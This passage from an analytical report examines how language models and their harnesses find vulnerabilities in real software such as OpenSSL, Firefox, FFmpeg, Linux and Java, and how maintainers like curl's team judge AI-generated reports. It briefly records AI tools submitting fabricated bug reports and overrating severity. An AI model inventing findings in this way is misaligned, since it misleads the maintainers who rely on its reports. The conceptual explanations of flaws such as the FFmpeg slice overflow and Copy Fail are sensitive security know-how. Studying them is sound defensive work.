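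Several more agents then assess each suspected flaw. Mandiant runs them on a setting that makes their reasoning more varied, and another agent weighs their assessments. This partly replaces the missing crash detector, but agents built on similar models can make the same mistake, so Mandiant's consultants reproduce every flaw themselves before counting it. The consultants also write the rules the agents use to check their conclusions, so much of the tool's security knowledge comes from people.

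### Is it the model or the harness?

If Anthropic's results depend mostly on the harness, anyone who builds a good one could match them with an ordinary commercial model. Restricting access to the best models would keep the ability scarce, at least for a while, if the results depend mostly on the model. Heelan's experiment suggests that both matter. Given the same 3,300 lines of code, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw he already knew about in 3 of 100 runs, and o3 found it in 8. Giving o3 more code lowered its success rate by more than the difference between the two models. The counts are small, and that difference could easily be luck.

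Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, argues in his APNIC article that the ability to find flaws lies in the harness as well as in the most advanced models. In his harness, a coordinating agent sends tasks to specialised agents and records progress in a journal, so that each agent can start with an empty context window. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness identified the OpenBSD flaw from the code but couldn't demonstrate it. Provos then switched to Opus 4.6 and, with "some manual steering", crashed a real OpenBSD system.

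This is weak evidence that he could have discovered the flaw the same way. Provos knew that it existed and pointed the system at the code containing it, while Anthropic's agents had to search a whole operating system without prior knowledge of any flaw. He did show that commercial models could recognise the flaw when directed to the right code and, with some help, prove that it was real.

Provos's new discoveries are better evidence. The same harness found unreported flaws in widely used open-source software, including one that had been there for 18 years. In that case the model was GLM 5.1 from the Chinese company Z.AI, whose models anyone can download. Provos hasn't named the affected projects because the fixes are still in progress, so outsiders can't yet check these claims. His investigations cost about $30 each with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. GLM used nearly three times as many tokens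 (the word fragments that models process) as the Claude models, and a smaller model couldn't run the workflow at all. Provos concludes that the harness still needs a model that meets a minimum standard.

Fort goes further in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* and argues that the system matters more than the model. He is the chief scientist of AISLE, which sells such a system and is credited with finding the twelve OpenSSL flaws. He extracted the relevant code from two of Anthropic's best-known finds and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted a buffer overflow in FreeBSD, another operating system, but only one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the OpenBSD question included a strong hint to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around.

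The FreeBSD result is also less impressive than eight out of eight suggests. At a reader's suggestion, Fort also tested models on the corrected code, and most of them reported that it was vulnerable too, three of them in all three attempts. A model that gives the same answer before and after the fix hasn't shown that it can recognise the flaw. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

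Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, addresses part of this problem. It describes a basic scanner that sends each file to a cheap model, has the model review its own findings several times, and never runs any code. Using one of OpenAI's smallest models, the scanner found the overflow in the full faulty FreeBSD file in two of three runs and correctly cleared the fixed version in all three. Fort then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and he looked closely at the 30 to 40 most promising. Some were real, previously unknown flaws, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. All his experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

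So a cheap model that reads everything can find new flaws if someone sorts through the results. But Fort doesn't claim the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw, and he says it would probably miss many of the more complex flaws AISLE has found.

Other attempts to reproduce the OpenBSD find had conflicting results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes eight tests on each of five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in which the company simply asked the model to find the vulnerability in a given file. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, none of the models correctly identified either the OpenBSD or the FreeBSD flaw. But Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 found both flaws, while GPT-5.4 found only the one in FreeBSD.

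The conflict may be due to differences between the harnesses or to chance. A model that finds a flaw in 8% of its runs will miss it eight times in a row about half the time. Semgrep's result therefore shows that these models don't find the flaws reliably, but not that they would have failed in a few dozen more runs.

The cleanest way to measure the model's contribution is to change only the model. Carlini and colleagues ran several Claude models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. The count more than doubled with the same harness, though Anthropic was testing its own product and most crashes aren't serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which Anthropic had invited to try Mythos Preview, found that other leading models in the same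 harness discovered "a fair number" of the same flaws. Those models did worse mainly at combining flaws into a working attack.

Lair still argued in *From AI Agents to RCE* (September 2026) that the advantage lies in how researchers assemble the system. But in his project, which found flaws in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, a human researcher guided the work and checked the findings. Some of the success people credit to such systems may therefore come from the skill of the person using them.

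For ordinary mistakes such as a missing length check, the evidence suggests that the harness matters more than the model, since cheap models can recognise many of them once the harness shows them the right code and filters out false alarms. Subtle flaws depend more on the model. Most of the small models failed to identify the OpenBSD flaw even with a hint, and nobody has publicly shown a cheap model finding it in a search of the whole system. The harness and the model also interact, so no fixed percentage can describe how much each contributes. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) cites earlier research in which reformatting the same prompt changed some models' results much more than others', so a harness tuned for one model may do little for another.

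## What have language models found in real software?

In late 2024, the record consisted of little more than one flaw in a database engine. By November 2026, AI companies claimed to have found thousands, many in programs that people had tested heavily for years. Nearly all the publicly described flaws are new instances of known kinds.

### From SQLite to OpenSSL

Google's Big Sleep found the database flaw in SQLite. SQLite uses −1 as a placeholder for a special column, but one routine treated it as a position in a list and wrote to the memory just before the list. The maintainers fixed the mistake on the day Google reported it, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google's researchers then ran the fuzzer AFL on the code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw.

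In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, and Big Sleep used those signs to identify it. If Google's account is right, some attackers knew of the flaw before the model found it.

In June 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a flaw and the old code, and has to write an input that makes the program crash. Some of the models' inputs also crashed versions in which the maintainers had already fixed the flaw in question. Following up such crashes helped the researchers identify 15 zero-days in the latest versions. Models with instructions to reproduce old flaws had come across new ones. (o3's discovery in Linux's file-sharing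 server dates from the same spring.)

The twelve OpenSSL flaws of January 2026 have better outside confirmation than most finds. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, which is AISLE's own account, lists one flaw of high severity, one of moderate and ten of low. The most serious is a buffer overflow that happens before the program checks any cryptographic key, so an attacker doesn't need a valid one. Three of the flaws date from 1998 to 2000, and one is older than OpenSSL because it came from an earlier library.

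AISLE says that people choose the targets and supervise the system but don't look for the flaws themselves. Tomas Mraz, OpenSSL's chief technology officer, confirmed that AISLE had disclosed all twelve flaws, but he can't confirm how AISLE found them. A human researcher also reported one of the twelve, 33 days after AISLE did, so a person could find at least that one.

The number of reported flaws then rose sharply. In Anthropic's February 2026 post on Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues say they found and validated more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They gave the model ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special harness. Anthropic's researchers checked the first findings and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers helped as the number grew. Anthropic had only begun to report the flaws to maintainers, so the figure of 500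 rested mainly on its own checks.

One of their examples is in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The model tried fuzzing it and then reading the code, but neither worked. It then read the project's change history, found an earlier security fix, and found another place where the same function still had the problem. Big Sleep's designers had built this technique, called variant analysis, into their method, but here the model used it without being told to.

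### One browser, several models

Progress is easier to see in Firefox, because Mozilla has judged the work of several generations of models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which showed some promise but raised too many false alarms to be practical.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

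Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in Mozilla's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, according to a statement by Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, quoted in Willison (2026). But The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that Mozilla's security advisory for that release lists only 41. Mozilla has long grouped memory errors found by its own staff under a single entry, which may explain much of the gap. Because of this grouping, nobody outside Mozilla can use the advisory to check the 271 one by one.

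Mozilla argued at the time that Firefox's defects are finite and that "we can finally find them all". Seven months later, OpenAI's researchers found 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity, using GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reports that OpenAI sent Mozilla reproducible tests and proposed patches. The model also showed that 30 issues Mozilla already knew about were more serious than previously reported.

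Some of the 81 flaws may be in code added after April, so they don't refute Mozilla's argument. However, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes the Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that the model found flaws even after several earlier models had helped to harden the browser, which suggests the earlier models missed a good many. The figures of 22, 271 and 81 don't form a trend because the searches differed in length and effort, and the last figure excludes flaws below high severity.

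SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that by June OpenAI's earlier models had also found five exploitable bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and more than ten in Safari. GPT-5.5 found one in Firefox, which Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards working attacks on popular software. Five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn. If they were withdrawn because the patch broke the attacks, several people had been relying on the flaw before Mozilla learned of the model's discovery.

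### What five million tests missed

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found potential flaws in much more software than Firefox, but it could describe only a few because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them as of April 2026. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's announcement, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

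FFmpeg decodes video in the common H.264 format. Each frame consists of one or more slices, each a run of 16-by-16-pixel blocks. To smooth the edge between two blocks, the decoder sometimes needs the pixels of the neighbouring block, but it may use them only if both blocks are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table recording which slice each block belongs to.

Each entry in the table can hold a number up to 65,535. FFmpeg initially sets every entry to 65,535 to mark that no slice owns that position yet. But it counts the slices using a larger integer type, which doesn't have that limit. Ordinary video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never gets near 65,535.

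Suppose an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. When the decoder handles a block from the last slice at the edge of the picture, it checks whether the position beyond the edge belongs to the same slice. The table holds 65,535 for that position, which matches the current slice number, so the decoder treats the position as a real block and writes outside its memory.

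The faulty line triggers the flaw only when the slice number has one particular value. A second slice in a frame may run new code, but the 40,000th runs the same code as the 39,999th, so a fuzzer that looks for new code isn't guided towards that value. AFL also keeps a rough count of how often each piece of code runs, but it treats all counts from 128 upwards alike. It can therefore rate a frame with 200 slices as highly as one with 60,000.

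The input is also unusually large. If every slice has at least one block of its own, the frame needs 65,536 blocks of 256 pixels, or about 16.8 million pixels. Fuzzers generally favour small inputs because they can run more of them per second.

AddressSanitizer would have caught the bad write if any test had caused it, so testers had an adequate oracle but lacked the right input. Someone reading the code can see that the counter can outgrow the table and work out what happens when it does. Carlini and colleagues found this flaw and several others in FFmpeg in several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000.

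Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe a similar case from February in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF relied on compressed data never being larger than the original. But GIF's compression method keeps a table of patterns from earlier in the data, and adds an extra marker to the output when the table fills up. Data that fills the table without compressing well can therefore come out larger than it went in and overflow the space set aside for it. The researchers note that tests could run every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the overflow, because it requires a particular sequence of operations.

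Both flaws are familiar kinds of mistake. Programmers have long known that a special value can collide with a real one, and Big Sleep's SQLite flaw also came from mishandling −1 as a placeholder (FFmpeg's 65,535 is what −1 becomes in a 16-bit number that can't be negative). The FFmpeg flaw's age and the number of tests it survived show that it was hard to find with the usual tools, but it isn't especially dangerous. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

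### Relatives of Dirty Pipe

Two Linux flaws from spring 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, belong to a family that became well known in 2022. When a program reads a file, Linux keeps the contents in an area of memory called the page cache, so that other programs can use them without going back to the disk. To save time, Linux can also give other parts of the system direct access to these pages instead of copying them. This is safe as long as those parts only read the pages.

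In 2022 the programmer Max Kellermann disclosed Dirty Pipe, a Linux vulnerability he had found while tracking down corrupted log files. Linux sometimes failed to clear an old setting that marked a piece of memory as safe to write to. A user with read-only access to a file could therefore change its cached copy. The file on the disk stayed the same, but every program that opened it got the altered version. If the file was a program that runs with administrator rights, the user could take over the machine.

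Theori, a security company, disclosed a Linux vulnerability called Copy Fail in April 2026. In 2017 Linux's developers had sped up part of its encryption code by letting it write its output over its input. One encryption routine also used the four bytes just past the end of its output as scratch space. Those bytes could fall in a page that the encryption code was sharing with the page cache, so an ordinary user could change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of a file. Each piece of code made sense if the memory belonged to the encryption code, but nobody had made sure that it did.

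Theori researcher Taeyang Lee and the company's AI system found Copy Fail together. Lee had the initial idea of examining how the encryption code handles borrowed pages, and the AI system then searched the code. The model therefore had a strong hint about where to look and what to look for, much as in variant analysis.

Dirty Frag followed in May. Hyunwoo Kim, who disclosed it, said it extends the family that includes Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail. It consists of two flaws in Linux's networking code, where decrypting data in place could again overwrite borrowed pages. How much a model contributed is less clear than with Copy Fail, so Dirty Frag is better evidence that the family had more members than it is of what models can do.

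Copy Fail and the FFmpeg flaw were both hard for automated tests to catch, but for different reasons. Copy Fail, like the chat server's room-deletion flaw, uses only valid memory and causes no crash.

These flaws are new instances of a known kind, though that kind was only four years old and had few known members. Nobody had reported these flaws, and a patch for Dirty Pipe does not stop them. The mistakes also differ, since Dirty Pipe came from a setting that nobody cleared and Copy Fail from writing output over borrowed input. But anyone who had studied Dirty Pipe knew that lending out cached pages was dangerous and could have searched for other code that borrows those pages and writes to them.

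### The Java flaw of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the security startup Calif disclosed a flaw in OpenJDK, the free version of Java on which most others are based. Otto (2026) explains in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that the flaw is in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing any data as plain text. On certain processors, Java speeds up this decoding with hand-written processor instructions. Given one kind of malformed text, these instructions miscalculate a length and write 64 bytes into a space that may hold as few as 50. Java rejects the text, but only after overwriting up to 14 bytes of neighbouring memory.

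This is a buffer overflow like the one in the chat server. Java normally prevents such overflows by checking every memory access, but the hand-written instructions bypass those checks. Carlini and colleagues found a similar weakness in a program that runs virtual machines. The program was written in a language designed to prevent memory errors, but the flaw was in one of the few places where the language lets a programmer turn that protection off.

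Quang Luong, a researcher at Calif, found the Java flaw in about an hour using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for less than $200. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, that figure excludes searches that found nothing. Volz and Freedman report in *AI helps find major security bug in Java* that the underlying model was GPT-6 Cyber.

Luong also guided the search. Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that he directed Codex to the compiler, the cryptography and other complex parts of OpenJDK. Most of its early findings were useless, and it flagged the flaw only after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting. Someone with less experience might have searched elsewhere or given up.

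Oracle, which owns the Java trademark, released a patch the same day. ITPro's *Java4Shell* reports that another company, Blackpoint Cyber, has reproduced attacks that crash a Java program and extract secrets from its memory. ITPro also suggests that the flaw had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, but this seems wrong. According to Mediasat, the flaw affects OpenJDK 17.0.6, released in January 2023, and later versions.

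### Which kinds of flaw dominate?

The table below lists the main finds in order. For the largest claims, the novelty level applies only to the publicly described flaws.

| Date | System | Target | Number found | How confirmed | Human role | Level of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Big Sleep (Google) | SQLite | 1 | Maintainers fixed it the same day | Chose the target and supplied recent code changes | New instance |
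| May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Linux file-sharing server | 1 | CVE and patch | Chose the code and sorted the reports | New instance |
| June 2025 | Several models (CyberGym) | Open-source projects | 15 | Crashes in the latest versions | Built the test and followed up the crashes | New instances |
| July 2025 | Big Sleep (Google) | SQLite | 1 | CVE and patch | Supplied clues about attackers' plans | New instance |
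| January 2026 | AISLE's system | OpenSSL | 12 | Maintainers issued CVEs and patches | Chose the target and reviewed reports and fixes | New instances |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Open-source projects | More than 500 of high severity | Anthropic and outside researchers; few patches yet | Chose targets, validated flaws and wrote patches | New instances |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Firefox | 22, including 14 of high severity | Mozilla rated them | Anthropic and Mozilla worked together | Mostly undescribed |
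| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Operating systems, browsers and other software | "Thousands" | Contractors had reviewed 198 reports; under 1% patched | Chose targets and checked the most serious reports | New instances |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Firefox | 271 | Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 150 | Mozilla's engineers built the harness | Mostly undescribed |
| April 2026 | Theori's system | Linux (Copy Fail) | 1 | CVE and patch | Supplied the initial idea | New instance |
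| By June 2026 | OpenAI's models | Chrome and Safari | 5 in Chrome, more than 10 in Safari | OpenAI's own report | OpenAI's researchers ran the search | Mostly undescribed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Firefox | 81 of high severity | Mozilla rated them and has fixed many | OpenAI's researchers ran the search | Mostly undescribed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, through Codex | Java | 1 | Oracle's patch; Blackpoint reproduced attacks | Chose the areas and kept prompting | New instance |

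The table leaves out OpenAI's Linux run. That run was mainly a test of writing exploits, but NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of the flaws it exploited were previously unknown. The table also leaves out a 23-year-old OpenBSD flaw in which the system kept using memory after releasing it. The Hacker News (2026) includes that flaw among OpenAI's finds.

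Memory errors dominate the published examples. One reason is that operating systems and browsers are mostly written in C and C++, which do little to prevent them. Another is that researchers have concentrated on finding them. Carlini and colleagues say they did so because AddressSanitizer can confirm memory errors and because their team knows them best. The February work on Opus 4.6 also focused on memory errors because they can be confirmed this way, and CyberGym counts only crashes.

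The results look different in a broader search. AISLE also found five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and its account describes at least four as failures to apply a rule. In one, curl could skip a check on a server's public key over a certain type of connection. In another, some security settings didn't work. Even among the OpenSSL flaws, one left the last few bytes of a message unencrypted.

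Mozilla's logs also record models trying attacks that don't depend on memory errors. Human researchers had broken out of Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla locked the templates. Its engineers later saw the models try the same method many times, and the lock blocked every attempt. A count of confirmed flaws leaves out failed attempts like these, so it understates the variety of attacks that models try.

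The record also over-represents open-source software, where anyone can search the code and read the fix. A company that finds a flaw in its own website will usually repair it without telling anyone. Such business software has many faults in permissions and payment rules, and fewer of the memory errors that fill the table. The share of memory errors in the record is therefore a poor guide to their share among all the flaws models could find.

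None of the published cases has involved a new class of vulnerability. Even the most obscure result from a missing check, a misused placeholder or a write to memory that belonged to something else. SecurityWeek quotes Holley as doubting that future models will unearth "entirely new forms of vulnerabilities". His view carries some weight because his team has examined hundreds of these findings, most of which outsiders haven't seen.

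However, the searches were very unlikely to find a new class of vulnerability. AddressSanitizer detects only the kinds of memory error it was designed to detect. If an agent found an unfamiliar kind of flaw, the tool would raise no alarm, and a reviewer might dismiss the agent's report as a mistake. The record is therefore good evidence that models can find new instances of known classes in heavily tested software, but only weak evidence that they can't find new classes.

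## How many of the reported findings are real and serious?

The totals in the table above measure different things. A finding has to pass several tests before it counts as a real and serious flaw, and a headline number may include findings from any stage. Each of the twelve OpenSSL flaws has a CVE and a patch. Most of the "thousands" that Anthropic cited in April 2026 were reports from Mythos Preview that no human expert had yet reviewed.

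### From a claim to an accepted flaw

Suppose a company points a model at the chat server and some related programs, and the model claims to have found 1,000 vulnerabilities. With invented numbers, the count might shrink like this:

| Step | Question | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Model's claim | | 1,000 |
| Reproduction | Does the fault occur when somebody else runs the test? | 600 |
| Removal of duplicates | How many separate flaws cause these faults? | 300 |
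| Reachability | Can an attacker trigger the flaw and gain something by it? | 120 |
| Acceptance | Do the maintainers agree that it breaks their security rules? | 80 |
| Severity | Do they rate it high or critical? | 10 |

Only 1% of the original claims are both real and serious, even though every step but the last keeps at least 40% of the findings. The company could truthfully announce 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, 300 reproducible flaws or ten serious ones.

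Trying to reproduce a reported bug catches reports that a model has made up. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, shows an example sent to the project. The supposedly faulty function didn't exist, and the debugger output was made up.

Duplicate reports are common because one mistake can show up in many places. If changing a name, creating an account and importing contacts all use the chat server's faulty copying routine, three agents may report three overflows, but one added check fixes them all. Different people also run the same tools on the same code and report the same flaw to maintainers.

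Reachability depends on what the attacker can already do. Suppose the chat server also copies names from its own settings file without checking their length. The overflow is real, but anyone able to edit that file already controls the server.

Attackers can often reach a flaw only under certain conditions. In October 2026 curl fixed a flaw that let a malicious server corrupt the memory of a computer uploading a file to it. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* explains that the victim has to upload a file of about 135 KB to the attacker's server, which also has to pass the victim's certificate checks. The finder managed to run code on the victim's machine. To do that, an attacker has to know exactly which copy of the program the victim is running and how its memory is laid out, so the developers expect most real attacks to cause only a crash.

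Maintainers then decide whether the fault breaks any promise they made. A library's manual may make the calling program responsible for checking lengths, so a missing check in the library is not the library's fault. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives examples of problems the team doesn't count as vulnerabilities. Two competent teams could reach different verdicts on the same fault because they promise their users different things.

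Many organisations rate a flaw's severity with CVSS, a formula that turns the flaw's properties into a score from 0 to 10. The curl team distrusts CVSS and picks one of four levels: low, medium, high or critical. Stenberg notes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that curl had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021 before the one it fixed in October.

### What the accuracy figures measure

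The best accuracy figure comes from Firefox. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6 and that all of them were real. They credit AddressSanitizer's automatic checks for this accuracy. If more than about 2.7% of such reports were false, the chance of getting 112 correct ones in a row would be below 5%.

However, the perfect score measures only whether the reported bugs were real. Ben Asher and colleagues counted only 22 Firefox vulnerabilities from Opus 4.6, 14 of them high severity. If the 112 bugs came from the same search, as seems likely, about one in five was a vulnerability and one in eight was serious.

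Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's severity ratings with those of human reviewers on 198 reports. The ratings were the same in 89% of the reports and within one level of each other in 98%.

Anthropic hired the reviewers and sent them only the most severe findings. The 198 reports were therefore probably not a random sample of the thousands of findings, and we can learn little from them about how well the model rates minor flaws. The model's ratings may also have influenced the reviewers if they saw them before making their own. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their remaining findings include more than a thousand critical flaws, assuming the results from the 198 hold for the rest.

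### The curl project's verdicts

The curl team has judged AI-assisted reports from many sources and published the results, including the rejections. It began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of submissions were AI-generated junk and only 5% of that year's had identified real vulnerabilities. A chatbot could produce a plausible report in minutes, and the chance of a reward made it worth sending, but the team had to investigate each one.

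In January 2026, the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week, January 16, 2026* (2026). Later that month, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) on daniel.haxx.se, he announced that curl would stop paying bug bounties. He described ending the payments as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

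The reports then improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, says that 15 to 16% of reports in spring 2026 were confirmed as vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as before the flood of AI reports, even though they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. When asked what the project had done, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Dropping the reward may also have helped by deterring people who hoped for easy money. But maintainers of many other projects, including the Linux kernel and Python, told him they had seen the same trend, which curl's own policy can't explain.

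By October, invented reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI in some way. They were usually accurate and often included a good test that triggered the problem. The models were still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity, though he says human reporters are too.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, May 2026, daniel.haxx.se) describes the results of running Mythos Preview on curl's 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg never received the access Anthropic had offered him through the Linux Foundation, so someone else ran the model and sent him the results. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned,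 and one was an ordinary bug. The model also described about twenty bugs that it didn't classify as vulnerabilities, and almost none were false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had already helped remove many of the easier flaws and that the model might do better on other programs.

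One scan was also a poor measure of how many flaws remained. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in June, six of them credited to AISLE. Most were probably in the code that Mythos Preview had examined a few weeks earlier.

AISLE did much better in August. It submitted 29 findings, and AISLE (2026) says that the curl team judged 28 valid and that 24 became CVEs. The acceptance rate is the company's own figure, but *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) confirms that the company's work led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found.

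Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, had a very different result. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that curl's team accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to prevent.

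About 83% of AISLE's findings became CVEs, while the curl team accepted 11% of the scanner's. These rates aren't a reliable comparison of the tools' accuracy, because AISLE's staff worked closely with the project and curl had already fixed what they found by November. The curl team had also begun to demand more before giving a flaw even a low rating.

The scanner was much better at finding faults than at judging their importance. By Stenberg's count, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but he considers such problems mostly theoretical because no user had run into them. Similarly, Willison's *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”* quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that about 75% of the security reports he receives contain something that needs attention.

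The curl results also show how much a severity figure depends on how it is calculated. The scanner rated one finding medium and 44 low. The curl team lowered the medium one to low, agreed with four of the low ratings and decided that the other 40 weren't vulnerabilities. The ratings matched exactly in 4 of 45 cases, or 9%, but if "not a vulnerability" counts as one level below low, all 45 were within one level. Anthropic's 98% for Mythos Preview is more informative because it came from more severe findings. Still, agreement within one level can conceal disagreement about whether a vulnerability exists.

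### When a benchmark rewards memory

Reports like these don't show how many flaws a model missed, so researchers also test models on benchmarks of known flaws, such as CyberGym. The answers are often public, though, so a model's training data may include the patch, the bug report and sometimes the input that causes the crash.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 known flaws. A model has memorized 30 of them and can work out a fifth of the remaining 70, or 14. It scores 44%, but in software it has never seen it would find only 20% of the flaws. A newer model might score higher because it was trained on more bug reports. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly for this reason and partly because Mythos Preview had solved most of their existing tests.

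One remedy is to test models on real flaws that nobody has published. But outsiders can't check a secret test, and keeping quiet about an unpatched flaw leaves users exposed. The flaws may also leak when testers send the code to AI companies' models.

Testers can also plant flaws, for instance by deleting a length check from a program. They then know what the model should find, and no bug report about that flaw exists. Memory can still help, because a model trained on the original program may detect that a line is missing. Planted flaws may also be simpler than those that survive years of testing in real software.

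Flaws that came to light after a model's training ended avoid both problems, and Cheng and colleagues used them for their smart-contract test. They stay useful only until the next model trains on them. The drawback of zero-days is that nobody has a list of the ones a model missed. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* explains that AISLE searched live software because it knew of no reliable benchmark that was hard enough, and used the maintainers' verdicts as its score. Those verdicts show how many of AISLE's reports were right, but not what share of the software's flaws it found.

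### Anthropic's sealed claims

Anthropic couldn't describe most of its April findings without helping attackers, so it published hashes of some of them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document of any length. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second document with the same hash.

Suppose a researcher writes a report on the chat server's missing length check and publishes only the report's hash. After the maintainers fix the flaw, she publishes the report itself. Anyone can then compute its hash and compare it with the one she published earlier. If they match, she must have had that exact report when she published the hash, so she can't have added details from the patch.

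A hash can't show that the report is correct, because a document full of mistakes can be hashed too. It also doesn't show how many other claims turned out to be false. Maintainers and outside researchers still have to test the flaw after the report appears.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document behind it once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw to the software's maintainers. One hash, for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, had not been replaced by 17 July 2026, which was within the limit. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's post, the deadline was 20 August.

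The deadline is later for flaws that Anthropic reported later, and outsiders usually don't know when a flaw was reported. A hash that is still closed after August therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise. But if many hashes stayed closed long after that, the claims behind them would deserve less trust.

### Interests on both sides

Anthropic and AISLE sell the systems whose results they publish, so both benefit from high counts. They also decide which successes to describe and when to stop counting. Each has reported flaws that maintainers later confirmed and fixed, so their figures shouldn't be dismissed, but readers need to know how many claims each company made in total and who checked them.

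Maintainers aren't neutral either. Stenberg and some of his colleagues sell support for curl, so they benefit from its reputation for security. A team with more reports than it can easily handle also has a reason to call a doubtful case an ordinary bug. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* argues that a maintainer's acceptance of a report is strong evidence because maintainers have many incentives not to accept one. Those incentives could also make counts of accepted flaws too low. Curl raised its standard during 2026, so the team might have accepted a flaw in spring that it would reject in November.

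Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). Anyone can now read the scanner's 45 claims and judge whether the team was right to reject 40 of them. With only a public patch, people can test the old version and see that the fault was real, but they can't tell how much of the work a model did or how many false claims came with the true one.

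The evidence is therefore strong for the flaws that AISLE found in OpenSSL and curl, and for the Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated itself. Anthropic's count of thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws is still an estimate. Most of the memory errors among them are probably real, but maintainers may accept far fewer at the severity that Anthropic claims. We can't estimate how many fewer from the curl results, because curl is much better tested than most software and the scanner had already rated nearly all of its findings there as low severity.

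## Can language models chain flaws into working attacks?

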